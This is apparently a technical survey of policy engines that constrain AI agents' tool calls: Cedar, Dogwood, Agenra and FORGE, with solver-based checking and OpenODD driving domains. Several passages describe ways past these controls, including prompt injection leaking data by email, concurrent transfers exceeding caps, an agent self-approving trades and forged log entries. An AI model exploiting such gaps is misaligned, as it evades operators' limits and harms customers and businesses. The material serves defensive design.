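Changing a temporal policy ends every active session on that engine. The next request in an old session fails, and the new session starts its totals from zero. If a customer has received €900 of a €1,000 allowance when the shop edits a temporal policy, the customer can receive another €1,000 later that day.

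### Three transfers at once

Agents often send several tool calls at the same time. In a case that InfoQ takes from AWS's announcement, an agent requests three transfers of $2,000 simultaneously, under a cap of $5,000. The engine decides on one after another, but none of the transfers has finished by the time it reaches the third. The outcome depends on which kind of event the policy adds up:

| Decision | Sum of responses | Sum of requests, including the current one |
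|---|---|---|
| Transfer 1 | $0: allow | $2,000: allow |
| Transfer 2 | $0: allow | $4,000: allow |
| Transfer 3 | $0: allow | $6,000: deny |

A policy that counts responses lets the agent pay out $6,000, while one that differs by a single word and counts requests stops it at $4,000. When requests are counted, a transfer that the engine authorizes but the bank rejects still uses up part of the cap, but for a spending limit that is better than letting the agent overspend.

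The same problem affects approvals. A policy in AWS's guide uses the `since` operator to make each approval valid for one transfer. Its condition holds if an approval came within the past hour and no transfer has completed since then. The policy has to test for a `response`, because the current transfer has already produced a `request` and would otherwise block itself. As a result, two transfers sent together both pass on one approval, because neither has completed when the engine decides. A safer design gives each approval a number, requires the transfer to carry it, and forbids the transfer if more than one request has used that number.

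An approval should also specify the action it covers. In the private banking example, the policy only checks that someone called the tool `approve_trade` with the argument `status` set to "approved". An agent with access to that tool could set the argument itself, and approval for one trade would count for any other. AWS has a better policy for selling shares. It requires the stock and number of shares to match in the approval and the sale, and the approved status to come from the tool's output.

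All of these rules depend on the event log. According to InfoQ, Dogwood's repository lists what anyone who runs the language is expected to provide: trusted timestamps, authenticated events, consistent names for actions and fields, durable storage, a record of decisions, and separation between the customers of a shared service. If a clock jumps an hour ahead, refunds from the past hour drop out of the window. An attacker who can write to the log can add a false approval. A developer who renames `refund` to `issue_refund` without carrying over the old events resets every refund count to zero.

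### Permissions that a call uses up

Another way to limit repetition is to let each call use up part of a permission. *Agenra* (Ammanaghatta Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) presents a policy language built on this idea. Its enforcement core runs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs about the program. A permission names an action, a set of resources and a quota, which is the number of times the agent may use the permission. It can also restrict the action's arguments. For each call, the engine goes through the permissions in order and counts the call against the first one that matches and has quota left.

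In the paper's example, an agent may delete two objects, A and B, once each. Call the permissions P and Q, in the order of the list:

- P: delete B, once
- Q: delete A, once

Now someone widens P so that it covers A as well as B.

| Sequence | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | Passes: A uses Q, B uses P | Fails: A uses P, and Q doesn't cover B |
| B, then A | Passes: B uses P, A uses Q | Passes in the same way |
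| A, then A | Fails: nothing is left for the second A | Passes: one deletion uses P, the other uses Q |

The wider permission blocks a legitimate sequence and allows a forbidden one. In Cedar, widening a `permit` can never cause a refusal, so an author used to Cedar won't expect the legitimate sequence to be blocked.

An engine can't always avoid the problem by choosing which permission to count an action against. Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues show why, using a result that Barth and Mitchell found for digital licences. Suppose permission P covers A and B, permission Q covers A and C, and each has a quota of one. When the agent deletes A, the engine has to count the deletion against P or Q before the next request arrives. If it chooses P, the agent can no longer delete B, and if it chooses Q, the agent can no longer delete C.

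The shop would have this problem if it allowed its agent one refund on order 17 and one goodwill payment on any order. If the goodwill permission is listed first, a refund on order 17 uses it up, and the agent can't make a goodwill payment on order 18. Listing the order 17 permission first fixes that, but order 17 can still receive both payments unless the goodwill permission excludes it. Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues also built a check for such changes and tried it on 51 policy revisions.

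Agenra deducts each call from the quota before the tool runs and doesn't add it back if the tool fails. Similarly, each approval covers one exact call, and the engine uses it up before the call runs, whereas AWS's one-time approval is used up only after a response. If a refund fails because of a network error, the agent therefore can't retry it, and a person has to step in. The proofs assume that the engine handles one call at a time.

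### Where the data came from

Agenra's main example adds a condition on where data comes from. The agent may email Alice the public fields of a private report once, using the address that a designated directory lookup returns. A rule that allows only public text would still let the agent send Alice other public text. An origin rule therefore requires the email body to come from the tool that selects the public fields, and doesn't accept the same words from another tool.

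Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, build a whole system, FORGE, around such questions. A time-ordered log shows what happened before an action. FORGE stores events in a graph, in which an arrow from one event to another means that the earlier one may have influenced the later one. Authors write policies in Datalog, a database language whose rules can refer to themselves:

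```
Tainted(e) :- UntrustedInput(e).
Tainted(e) :- DependsOn(e, d), Tainted(d).
Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).
```

`:-` means "if", and a comma means "and". An event is tainted if it is untrusted input or depends on a tainted event, however many steps lie between them. Two similar rules define `HasSecret`. The last line blocks an external message that depends on both untrusted and secret material. In the paper's example, an agent reads a supplier's document containing a hidden instruction, reads a confidential file, and then tries to send an email outside the company. The email depends on both files, so FORGE blocks it.

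Suppose instead that one agent reads these files while another, which has seen neither, sends a newsletter. A rule over a shared log, such as "no external email within an hour of reading a confidential file", would block the newsletter. FORGE would allow it because no arrow leads from the files to the newsletter. This advantage shrinks with a single agent, because FORGE treats everything in the model's conversation history as a possible influence on its next message. Once the agent has read the confidential file, all its later emails in that conversation count as secret, much as they would under a log rule.

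Palumbo and colleagues ran four quantitative tests. In one, an agent using GPT-4.1-mini summarized documents and emailed the summaries. All five attacks succeeded when the agent had a prompt against leaking data, but none succeeded under any of three FORGE configurations. The agent completed the harmless task every time. Another test used MALADE, a system of several agents that looks for links between drugs and health outcomes. In 15 trials, the agents made 40 unauthorized queries to a US drug database without FORGE and none with it. All 15 answers were correct both with and without FORGE. The average trial took 67.3 seconds with FORGE, up from 59.4, because blocked agents had to request approval and try again.

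The test closest to a refund agent is τ²-Bench, a set of simulated customer service tasks. The researchers translated the written rules of an airline and a retailer into Datalog and ran 164 tasks four times with each of three models. Average success rose from 74.7% to 81.5% for the airline and from 86.3% to 87.4% for the retailer. Refusals that included an explanation evidently helped some agents correct themselves. On the airline tasks, GPT-5.2 improved from 63.0% to 77.5%, but Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview fell from 82.5% to 81.0%.

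Results on the AgentDojo benchmark show the downsides security can have. An agent using GPT-4o, now an old model, went through 97 harmless tasks and 949 attacked runs, five times in each configuration. In the configurations below, the software also repeated the user's request after each batch of tool results, which is itself a simple defence.

| Added defence | Successful attacks | Harmless tasks completed | Tasks completed under attack |
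|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.1% | 83.7% | 72.5% |
| A model picks the permitted tools in advance | 3.1% | 73.4% | 69.5% |
| FORGE, strict information-flow policy | 0.6% | 33.2% | 34.4% |
| FORGE, policy on the origin of each argument | 0.9% | 62.5% | 63.8% |

The strict policy blocks important actions as soon as the agent has read anything untrusted. Checking each argument's origin preserves almost twice as much of the work with about the same security. A shop might still prefer the simple tool filter, which lets more attacks through but blocks less of the work. None of the four tests compares the graph with a monitor that reads the same events as a time-ordered log, so they show that FORGE's policies work but not how much the graph contributes.

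### What a history costs

Unlike a stateless engine, an engine with temporal rules has to store past events, and InfoQ notes that Dogwood's evaluation time can depend on the length of the log. AWS allows at most 25 temporal policies per engine and three temporal operators per policy, and it publishes the time spent on them as a metric the shop can monitor. FORGE's graph was fast enough in the airline test, where its monitor made half of all decisions in less than 0.2 milliseconds with 32 agents running at once. A quota in Agenra needs only one counter, however many calls the agent makes, but a counter alone can't express "per hour", because the engine also has to track when each use expires. Another drawback of Dogwood's temporal conditions is that Cedar's automated analysis doesn't cover them.

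The log also contains sensitive data. Dogwood's events include the arguments of each call, and a `response` includes the results too. If the refund tool takes an optional `reason`, as in the schema generated from the shop's tool manifest, the log will include anything the agent wrote there about a customer's illness or divorce. AWS deletes these events after 24 hours, which limits the damage from a leak, but they will be gone if someone investigates a suspicious refund a week later. The shop needs a separate record of decisions, with its own retention period, for such investigations. The caps in this section need only the order number, amount and time, so the shop can drop `reason` from the tool and keep the explanation with the customer's correspondence.

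## Checking the document before it is used

Most of the mistakes in the earlier examples showed up only when someone read a rule closely or tried it on the right request. A shop whose rules change every month needs a program that checks the envelope before it goes live. Checks can support three claims. The first is that the document is consistent, so that each rule can apply and no rule cancels another by accident. The second is that the engine's decisions follow from the document. The third is that the limits are right for this agent and this shop. Programs can now prove a good deal about consistency and the engine, but people still have to judge the limits.

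### Five questions for a solver

A test tries one request at a time, while an SMT solver can reason about all possible requests at once. The solver takes logical formulas over numbers, text and other types, and decides whether any choice of values makes them all true. If so, the formulas are satisfiable, and the solver can return those values as an example. Otherwise, they are unsatisfiable.

Most questions about an envelope reduce to this one. Each letter in the table stands for a formula that is true when a rule applies, a situation holds or a document accepts a request.

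| Question | Formula to test | Result the author wants |
|---|---|---|
| Can rule R ever apply? | R | satisfiable |
| Does permission P survive prohibition F? | P ∧ ¬F | satisfiable |
| Is situation S inside document D? | S ∧ ¬D | unsatisfiable |
| Does document A fit inside document B? | A ∧ ¬B | unsatisfiable |
| What did the change from O to N do? | N ∧ ¬O, then O ∧ ¬N | only the intended changes |

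Suppose the shop decides to refund postage too and changes "amount ≤ price" to "amount ≤ price + postage". For N ∧ ¬O, the solver might return a €95 refund on an €80 order with €15 postage, which the shop wanted to allow. For O ∧ ¬N, it should find nothing, because no refund that used to pass should now fail. But unless the author adds that postage can't be negative, the solver will find an example with a postage of −1 cent.

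ASAM wanted OpenODD to support such comparisons. In one user story in its concept paper, a data scientist has two versions of an ODD and needs to know which driving scenarios the new one added or removed. The paper also calls for checkers that prevent inconsistencies when someone combines several ODD files.

### A parking lot in the snow

VeriODD, the translator by Rafie and colleagues, answers some of these questions for driving. Its main example is a parking assistant. With shortened names, the ODD in YAML is:

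```
supported:
  INCLUDE_AND:
    length: > 12 m
    curve: true

unsupported:
  INCLUDE_AND:
    surface:
      - puddle
      - snow
    location:
      - shoulder
      - partly_in_lane

odd:
  INCLUDE_AND:
    - supported
  EXCLUDE_OR:
    - unsupported
```

A list under an attribute means "any of these". The parking lot must be longer than 12 metres and on a curve. The ODD excludes it if the ground has puddles or snow and the lot is also on the shoulder or partly in the car's own lane. VeriODD turns the YAML into a formula that people can review:

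supported = (length > 12) ∧ curve

unsupported = (surface = puddle ∨ surface = snow) ∧ (location = shoulder ∨ location = partly in lane)

odd = supported ∧ ¬unsupported

It also writes the formula in SMT-LIB, the standard input language for SMT solvers, and passes it to a solver called Z3.

Now take a 13-metre lot on a curve, with snow, on the shoulder:

1. `supported` is true, because 13 is more than 12 and the lot is on a curve.
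2. `unsupported` is true, because there is snow and the lot is on the shoulder.
3. `odd` is therefore true ∧ ¬true, which is false.

VeriODD gives Z3 the situation and the ODD together. No values can make both true, so Z3 returns "unsatisfiable", which means the car is outside its ODD.

The user chooses which module to test. Testing `supported` alone gives "satisfiable" for the same snowy lot, so software that makes this check while the car is driving should always use the top module. The user can also test whether the ODD is consistent by leaving out the situation. "Satisfiable" then means only that at least one situation is inside the ODD. An ODD with ten alternatives would pass even if nine were impossible, so the author should test each alternative separately.

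Rafie and colleagues wrote 145 unit tests, which compare VeriODD's output with the expected text. These tests catch accidental changes to the translation. They would not catch an error if the developers had misunderstood what a piece of YAML means, because the expected text would contain the same error.

They also measured the running time for 10 to 5,000 situations. One ODD was the parking example, which they count as having 6 variables (it has four attributes, used in six comparisons), and the other had 1,000 variables. For both, the time grew roughly in proportion to the number of situations, as expected when each situation gets a new solver. When every value is known, a program doesn't need a solver, because it can put the values into the formula as in the three steps above. A solver is more useful when some values are unknown, but VeriODD's query can then be misleading.

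### When the surface is missing

Suppose the car's camera can't tell what the ground is like, so the situation contains a length, a curve and a location but no surface. VeriODD's formula still declares `surface` as a piece of text but gives it no value. Z3 may fill in any text that makes the formula true, such as "dry", and it returns "satisfiable" even if the shoulder is covered in snow.

"Satisfiable" here means that the car is inside its ODD for at least one possible surface. To show that it is inside for every possible surface, the query has to look for a surface that would put the car outside:

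```
(assert (= length 13))
(assert curve)
(assert (= location "shoulder"))
(assert (not odd))
(check-sat)
```

The first three lines describe the situation, the fourth requires the ODD to be false, and the last runs the solver. This query is satisfiable, for example with snow, so the car can't count as inside. Running both queries separates four cases:

| Situation with `odd` | Situation with `not odd` | Meaning |
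|---|---|---|
| satisfiable | unsatisfiable | inside, whatever the missing values are |
| unsatisfiable | satisfiable | outside, whatever the missing values are |
| satisfiable | satisfiable | depends on the missing values |
| unsatisfiable | unsatisfiable | the situation is impossible |

If the lot is in a marked bay and not on the shoulder, the first row applies whatever the surface. A checker that rejected every incomplete situation would stop the car unnecessarily.

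The last row is necessary because an impossible situation would otherwise pass. If two sensors report lengths of 13 and 14 metres, no length can match both, so the corrected query on its own returns "unsatisfiable", which should mean "inside".

Both queries also need the taxonomy's list of permitted values. Suppose a supplier's software reports the surface as "snowy", while the ODD uses "snow". To the solver these are different texts, so the ground has neither puddles nor snow, and both queries put the car inside its ODD. One more line fixes this:

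```
(assert (or (= surface "dry") (= surface "puddle")
            (= surface "snow")))
```

Now both queries are unsatisfiable, and the fourth row exposes the error.

The refund agent needs the same precaution. If the language detector reports nothing, a query like VeriODD's would be satisfiable for every order in euros, because the message could be in English.

### A city's conditions and a vehicle's limits

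The vehicle in ASAM's concept paper may drive itself in the city only if its ODD contains every situation expected there, which means that City ∧ ¬Vehicle must be unsatisfiable.

| Attribute | City | Vehicle | In the city only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic density | low, medium, high | low, medium | high |
| Road users | all except lorries | all except cyclists | cyclists |
| Weather | sun, rain, fog, snow | sun, rain | fog, snow |
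| Ramps and highway exits | listed | not listed | ramps and exits |
| Speed | up to 60 km/h | up to 50 km/h | 50 to 60 km/h |

One counterexample, such as light traffic in fog, is enough to keep the vehicle out of the city. To find the other gaps, a program can add "no fog" to the query and run it again, excluding each new gap in the same way until the solver finds no more. The vehicle can also handle lorries, which the city doesn't have, but this doesn't matter because the vehicle's limits only have to cover the city's conditions.

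ASAM doesn't count the last row as a gap. The city's figure is the speed of the surrounding traffic, and the vehicle's is its own top speed. A car that can do 50 km/h can still cope with traffic doing 60. (It would be a gap on a highway where the law requires vehicles to be capable of 60.) But both documents call the attribute `speed`, so a solver would report a gap. To avoid this, the documents would have to use two names, such as `traffic_speed` and `own_speed`.

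The row about ramps shows the opposite error. The city's diagram includes ramps and highway exits, but ASAM leaves them out of both its comparison diagram and its list of differences. The vehicle's ODD doesn't mention ramps, fog or snow. ASAM treats fog and snow as outside the ODD, so by the same rule ramps are outside it too. A solver would have found this difference, which a person comparing two short lists missed.

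### Why a solver can analyse Cedar

No program can answer these questions for every piece of code in a general programming language. Cedar's designers left out the features that make the questions unanswerable in general. *Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) explains that policies have no general loops or side effects, and that the schema gives every attribute a type. Each Cedar type has a close counterpart in the solver. A `Long` becomes a 64-bit number, and an optional attribute becomes a value that may be absent. The translation also represents errors, so the solver can find the overflow that Cedar's validator misses.

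Groups were harder to translate. Suppose the shop sorts its customers into groups, which can belong to other groups. Cedar doesn't allow circles, so "VIP" can't be inside "regular" while "regular" is inside "VIP". A solver without this rule could return such a circle as a counterexample, and the shop would look for a problem that doesn't exist. But stating the rule for all possible groups would make the formula undecidable, and the solver might run out of time or return "unknown". Cedar's translator therefore states the rule only for the finitely many entities that the policy can refer to, which Cutler and colleagues proved is enough.

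The resulting analysis is sound, meaning that if it reports that a property holds, the property holds for every request, and complete, meaning that if it reports a violation, some request violates the property. Cutler and colleagues first proved this by hand. *SymCert* (Torlak, 2026) proves it in Lean for the full language and for five analyses: whether a set of policies denies everything, whether it allows everything, whether one set allows everything another allows, whether two sets are equivalent, and whether they have no allowed request in common.

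In Torlak's example, a policy lets users of a learning platform take introductory computer science courses, and the analysis checks whether the policy denies every request. The solver finds a counterexample in which Alice takes the course "Lean 101", but in its raw answer the category "All" belongs to itself, which Cedar forbids. SymCert repairs such details before it shows the counterexample, so the policy writer gets a request that could really occur.

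The proofs assume that the solver works correctly and that the data fit the schema and include every entity the policies mention. They therefore don't cover the shop's old orders that lost their `refunded` field. If the shop declares the field optional in the schema, the solver also considers orders without it.

### What Cedar's analysis finds

AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* describes an open-source tool that compares two sets of policies. For each action, it reports whether the new set is equivalent to the old one, more permissive, less permissive or incomparable (each allows something the other doesn't). In the announcement's example, a photo-sharing app has a single policy that lets owners see their own photos and lets everyone see image files that aren't private. A developer splits it into three: a permission for owners, a permission for image files and a prohibition on private files.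 The new version is easier to read, but the tool reports it as less permissive because the prohibition also stops owners from seeing their own private photos. Replacing the prohibition with an `unless` clause on the image-file permission makes the two versions equivalent.

The tool also looks for problems within one set of policies, such as a shadowed `permit`, which has no effect because another `permit` already allows the same requests. This check would catch the fog rule that an author mistakenly wrote as a second `permit`, because the general speed `permit` already covers it.

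AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* applies the analysis to agents. In one example, a refund policy can never apply because its author wrote "and" instead of "or", which requires the customer to be in the Gold and Platinum tiers at once. In another, a policy has an `unless` clause that blocks bulk discounts on limited editions, and someone adds a condition that limits the clause to orders of more than 200 units. The tool reports the new version as more permissive, even though the added condition makes it look stricter, because the exception is now narrower. An order for 73 limited-edition units now gets the discount.

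Besides checking the policies it drafts, AgentCore checks the whole set when someone attaches policies to a gateway. If it finds an error, it rejects the change and reports the reason.

The standard checks find rules that have no effect, so a faulty rule that still has some effect can escape them. In another of AWS's examples, a `permit` allows Gold customers refunds below $100, and a `forbid` blocks Gold and Platinum refunds below $500. The tool reports the conflict because the `forbid` blocks every refund the `permit` allows. If the `permit` went up to $600, Gold customers would still be refused refunds below $500 but could get refunds between $500 and $600, and the check for overridden permissions would find nothing. The policy author could catch this error by comparing the policies with a separate one that describes the intended result.

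The analysis is fast on small examples. Torlak ran a demonstration tool on all eight example applications that Cedar's developers have published. A typical query took less than 20 milliseconds to generate and less than 40 to solve, and no application took more than 7 seconds in total. In three of the eight, the tool found redundant policies or policies that unintentionally hid others, so even people who know Cedar well evidently make these mistakes. The largest example had only 15 policies, so the timings don't show how long the analysis would take for a company with thousands.

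### Checking the engine against a model

A proof about a policy helps the shop only if the engine follows the same rules as the proof. *How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline et al., 2024) describes how the developers checked this. They modeled the engine and validator in about 1,700 lines of Lean, compared with nearly 16,000 lines of production Rust code. They then proved that the model follows Cedar's rules for combining `permit` and `forbid` policies, that a validated policy never causes a type error, and that every evaluation ends.

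While writing the proofs, they found four bugs in the validator, one of which could have made it run forever.

These proofs are about the model, but customers run the Rust program. The developers therefore generate millions of random policies and requests, run both versions on them and look for cases where the answers differ. Completely random policies would mostly refer to attributes that don't exist, so the generator first creates a schema, then data that fit it, and then policies and requests that use the data. Each test runs for six hours every day.

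This random testing, together with tests of individual properties, found 21 more bugs. In six, the model and the program gave different authorization results, and one led the developers to replace an external package that misread internet addresses. Another six appeared when the developers printed a policy as text and read it back in.

The parser, which reads the policy text, has no Lean model. If the parser dropped a "not", the engine would correctly evaluate the wrong policy. "Correctly" here means only that the engine follows Cedar's specification, which still allows the second refund on an order with a missing field.

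### Testing Rego policies

For Rego, authors rely mainly on tests and type checking. Open Policy Agent's test command runs every rule whose name begins with `test_`. A test for the shop's policy could be:

```
test_no_second_refund if {
  not authz with input as {
    "language": "English",
    "order": {"currency": "EUR", "refunded": true}
  }
}
```

`with input as` replaces the real input with the one in braces, and the test passes if `authz` isn't true.

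Type checking catches a mistake that tests can miss. If the author misspells `currency` as `curency` in the rule and copies the misspelling into the test, the test passes, but the type checker reports the unknown field.

An author can test a small policy on every possible input. The shop's rule uses a language (English, German, other or missing), a currency (euro, other or missing) and an earlier refund (yes, no or missing), which gives 4 × 3 × 3 = 36 inputs. The policy should allow only two of them, English and German messages about euro orders without an earlier refund. The first version of the Rego policy allows four, because it also accepts both languages when the refund field is missing. An author who tests all 36 inputs will find this error without having to anticipate it.

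Testing every input becomes impractical when the inputs include numbers with many possible values. If the policy also compares an amount with a price, and each can be any whole number of cents from 1 to 20,000, there are 14.4 billion inputs. The author can instead test amounts just below, at and just above the price, but this covers only the boundaries the author knows about.

Cutler and colleagues, who compared Cedar with Rego and another language, wrote in 2024 that no earlier authorization language had a solver translation that was decidable, sound and complete. Rego is hard to translate this way partly because a policy can work through lists of any length or call a function that fetches data from another server, and a solver can't determine from the policy what that server will return. A translator could still handle a restricted part of Rego, as VeriODD does for ODDs. The shop's first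 policy uses only comparisons, lists of fixed values, and the operators "and", "or" and "not", all of which Z3 can handle.

### Checking rules about earlier events

Cedar's analysis can't check a set of policies that uses Dogwood's temporal conditions, and according to InfoQ, AWS made Dogwood a separate language for this reason. If the shop adds temporal conditions, its rules become harder to understand and it loses the proofs. AWS offers a log-only mode that records what a temporal policy would decide without enforcing it, which is useful but covers only the sequences that occur during the trial.

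The shop can recover some of the analysis by hand. In a copy of the policies, the author can replace each condition with a Boolean attribute, such as `price_is_fresh`, and let the solver try both values. If no combination allows a forbidden action, no real history can allow it. The solver may also report violations that can't happen, because it can combine values that never occur together. This check would have exposed the error in AWS's private banking tutorial, where any one of seven permissions could allow a trade. The solver would have found that a $20,000 trade was still allowed with `price_is_fresh` set to false.

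Agenra needs a different kind of comparison because its permissions have quotas that calls use up, so widening a permission can block work that used to succeed. Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues check whether every sequence of calls that passed under the old policy still passes under the new one. Their checker accepts some changes by their form alone: higher quotas, permissions added at the end of the list, and swaps between neighbouring permissions that never match the same call. For other changes, it looks for a simulation, which pairs each state of the old quota counters with a state of the new ones. In each pair, the new permissions must be able to cover any call that the old ones can, and the counters after the call must again form a pair. Checking every single call this way is therefore enough to cover sequences of any length.

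The researchers tested the checker on 51 revisions, including all 24 ways to order a list of four permissions. A separately written program explored every possible sequence and found that 21 revisions kept all the old workflows, while 30 broke at least one. The checker certified all 21 (16 by their form and 5 by simulation) and none of the 30. The researchers wrote the revisions themselves, and they say the collection is neither evidence of completeness nor a representative sample. A revision that the checker refuses to certify may still be harmless.

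One test used a real change to Dyad, an open-source app builder that raised its limit on free agent messages from five to ten. The checker certified the increase. However, Dyad gives back quota when a message fails and resets the limit after a time. Agenra's model includes neither behavior, so the certificate applies only to successful messages within one period.

A revision that keeps the old workflows isn't necessarily safe. In the researchers' main example, an agent may email a report once. Raising that quota to two preserves every workflow and gets a certificate, but also lets the agent send a second email. The shop would also get a certificate if it raised its quota from one refund per order to two.

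### Whether the limits are right

The shop's rule "amount ≤ price" is consistent, and Cedar's engine will apply it correctly, but the rule also allows a refund of −€80 because a `Long` can be negative. Depending on the payment tool, this refund might fail or charge the customer €80. A solver can find the problem immediately, but only if someone asks whether the policy allows amounts below zero. If the author wrote a limit of 20,000 in cents and the tool reads it in euros, the solver can't detect the mismatch, because the policy contains no units.

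An author can easily leave out a requirement, even with a verified engine, as the report example from Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues shows. One rule restricts where the email text comes from, but an attacker's text still passes if the agent first runs it through the tool that selects the public fields. The gap closes only with another rule requiring the tool's input to be the original report. The engine enforced each version correctly, but it couldn't detect the missing rule.

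Evidence for the design conditions has to come from the agent itself. A solver can prove that the envelope accepts German messages about euro orders, but only tests on German messages can show that the agent understands them. A solver can help choose those tests, because it can produce examples on either side of any limit. The scenario editor in ASAM's concept paper wants similar scenarios at the boundaries of an ODD, to see whether the vehicle falls back safely when it leaves the ODD. The shop could use the solver to generate one accepted and one refused request for each rule and show them to the manager who sets the refund policy. Without reading any Cedar, the manager can judge whether a German customer should get €80 back for a broken vase, and the developers can then run the agent on the same case.

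## Enforcing, translating and exchanging the document

A checked envelope has no effect until a program reads it. Simulators, editors and test planners are the usual readers of OpenODD documents, which companies and authorities also have to exchange. With Cedar and Open Policy Agent, an engine reads the policy and decides whether the next tool call may run.

### One ODD in three formats

Skoglund and colleagues write that ODDs have been hard to connect to automated testing because existing standards such as ISO 34503 rely on natural language and offer no standard way to exchange an ODD between programs. OpenODD addresses this with one data model and three ways to write it. Programs can easily read and compare YAML, while someone who doesn't program can edit a table in a spreadsheet. A test engineer can use OpenSCENARIO DSL to write both the ODD and the driving scenarios that test it. ASAM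 recommends OpenSCENARIO DSL for simulation, test tracks and the analysis of recorded drives.

Part of the shop's rule could look like this in YAML, in the style of VeriODD's input:

```
conditions:
  INCLUDE_AND:
    currency: euro
    language:
      - en
      - de
```

A table could hold the same content (OpenODD's own layout may differ):

| Module | Section | Operator | Attribute | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
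| conditions | include | AND | currency | euro |
| conditions | include | AND | language | en or de |

A careless translator could write separate rows for `en` and `de`. Under AND, a message would then have to be in both languages at once, and the ODD would be empty.

Another problem arises if the shop adds Norwegian, whose language code is `no`. Many programs that read YAML interpret an unquoted `no` as "false", so the spreadsheet would list the languages as en, de and FALSE. The author has to put the code in quotation marks.

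A useful test is to convert the YAML to a table and back, then check that both YAML versions accept the same situations. This would expose the empty ODD, but not the Norwegian mistake if the program reads `no` as "false" both times.

### Who uses OpenODD

Volkswagen is the clearest industrial example since the release in April 2025. *Interoperability and cross‑domain collaboration take center stage at ASAM’s Technical Seminar 2026* (Iggulden, 2026) reports on a talk by Andreas Richter, who manages ODDs at Volkswagen's commercial vehicle division. Richter described the use of OpenODD at MOIA America, the group's self-driving affiliate. Volkswagen's software validates taxonomies and modules, handles names in several languages, and connects the ODD to tools for scenarios and requirements. It also searches map data for new areas where the vehicles could operate and for difficult test routes.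 These uses are all preparatory, and Iggulden does not report OpenODD being used to stop a vehicle on the road.

There is little other public evidence of use. The OpenODD DSL editor generates YAML, but anyone who wants the packaged program has to request it from Cognisarc by email. Rafie and colleagues tried VeriODD on confidential material from a carmaker. That trial may not be independent of the Volkswagen example, because an A. Richter co-wrote the 2022 paper that VeriODD's taxonomy builds on. After 20 months, the public record consists of one carmaker, one editor and one research tool, though companies may well use OpenODD without publishing anything.

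Interest in machine-readable ODDs is wider than that. ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle Technology Conference's *Specifying an ODD* (2025) describes a May 2025 workshop that taught engineers how to assemble one from parts written by several teams. The presenters came from Volkswagen and three engineering software suppliers, although the programme doesn't name OpenODD. Foretellix, one of the companies that wrote the standard, sells a platform that looks for gaps in test coverage by checking which parts of the ODD are missing from recorded drives, according to Just Auto's *Foretellix Voxel51 launch joint toolchain*.

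In its simplest form, coverage is a fraction:

coverage = combinations tested inside the ODD ÷ all combinations inside the ODD

The shop's ODD contains two combinations of language and currency. If all 400 test conversations were in English, its coverage would be 1/2. A program can calculate coverage only if the ODD and the test records use the same attributes.

Regulators also use the ODD when approving automated driving systems. Eriksson (2026), in *A Laboratory on the Road*, analyses Regulation 2022/1426, Europe's first framework for such approvals. Because regulators can't fully inspect how a system will behave, they use the ODD to limit where it may drive and test its overall behaviour in scenarios. They then continue testing on the road and monitor vehicles after they go on sale. Eriksson argues that approval therefore never settles the risks, and that the public becomes part of a continuing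 experiment. An ODD makes the limits of that experiment explicit, but it doesn't show that the vehicle is safe within them.

### One refund through AgentCore

Suppose the shop's agent runs on AgentCore and a customer wants €80 back for a broken vase. AWS describes the following route, here applied to the refund:

1. The agent asks the gateway which tools are available. The gateway works out which tools the policies would refuse whatever the arguments, and leaves them off the list.
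2. The agent calls the refund tool, and the gateway intercepts the call.
3. The gateway puts together a Cedar request. Facts about the user come from the login token, while the amount comes from the arguments that the model wrote.
4. The engine evaluates the request against the shop's policies and denies it by default.
5. If the answer is "allow", the gateway passes the call to the refund tool. Otherwise the tool never receives it.
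6. The decision goes into the logs and metrics of CloudWatch, AWS's monitoring service.

Hiding a tool mainly saves the agent from pointless attempts to call it. The protection comes from the engine, which would refuse the call in step 4 anyway. AWS argues that hiding a tool removes a whole class of risk, because a model can't call a tool that isn't in its context, but an attacker's message could put the tool's name there.

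The engine can also call other services during step 4. According to AWS, a policy written in Dogwood can use a score from Guardrails, AWS's content filter, that estimates whether a message contains a prompt attack. The engine applies the policy's threshold consistently, but the score is an estimate, so an attack that scores below the threshold passes.

### A trial without enforcement

A shop can use AgentCore's log-only mode, which records decisions without enforcing them, to see how new policies would affect real work. After a week, the shop can read the logged refusals and separate the ones it wanted from those that would have blocked a legitimate refund.

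The log-only trial doesn't block any actions, so the shop should keep its old limits in the payment tool until the trial ends. The log can also be misleading. Suppose the policy would have refused a €95 refund on an €80 order. Under enforcement, the agent might have tried again with €80. In log-only mode, the €95 is paid and the order counts as refunded, so the log doesn't show how the agent would have reacted to a refusal.

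### Policies drafted from plain English

AgentCore can also draft policies from an English description. A language model translates the description into Cedar, and Cedar's validator and the solver-based analysis then check the draft. The errors go back to the model, which corrects its draft. AWS reports that this loop makes the drafts significantly more accurate, but gives no figure.

Neither check shows whether the policy matches what its author meant. If the author writes "Customers can get a refund within 14 days," the model might count from the order date or the delivery date. Both versions pass because they use existing attributes and neither allows or refuses everything. But if the parcel took ten days to arrive, counting from the order date leaves the customer four days after delivery to ask for a refund, instead of 14. The author should check the draft against a few examples with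 specific dates.

### Cedar inside the agent's own process

Cedar can be used without AWS's gateway. NVIDIA's OpenShell is adopting it for a sandbox. Strands Agents, AWS's open-source framework, can evaluate Cedar policies inside the program that runs the agent. Jinno (2026), in *I tried writing tool authorization for Strands Agents with Cedar policies*, tested the Strands option in July 2026 with Claude Haiku 4.5.

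Jinno gave an agent two tools, `search` and `delete_record`, and a policy that permitted only `search`. When asked to search and then delete record 42, the agent found the records, but Strands blocked the deletion before the tool's code ran. Strands returned the refusal to the model as the result of the call, and the model reported to the user that the deletion had failed.

Strands also counts how often the agent has called each tool. Jinno wanted to allow two emails and wrote:

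```
permit(principal, action == Action::"send_email", resource)
when { context.session.call_count < 3 };
```

The agent sent two of three emails and Strands blocked the third. The count includes the current call, so `< 3` means "at most two". An author who assumed the count covered only earlier calls would set the limit one too low.

Several safeguards depend on how the developer sets up Strands:

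- Without a function that identifies the user, Strands treats everyone as the same anonymous user. If the function exists but finds no user, Strands refuses every call.
- Strands compares the policy with the tools only if the developer supplies their definitions. In Jinno's test, this caught the misspelled action `serch` at startup.
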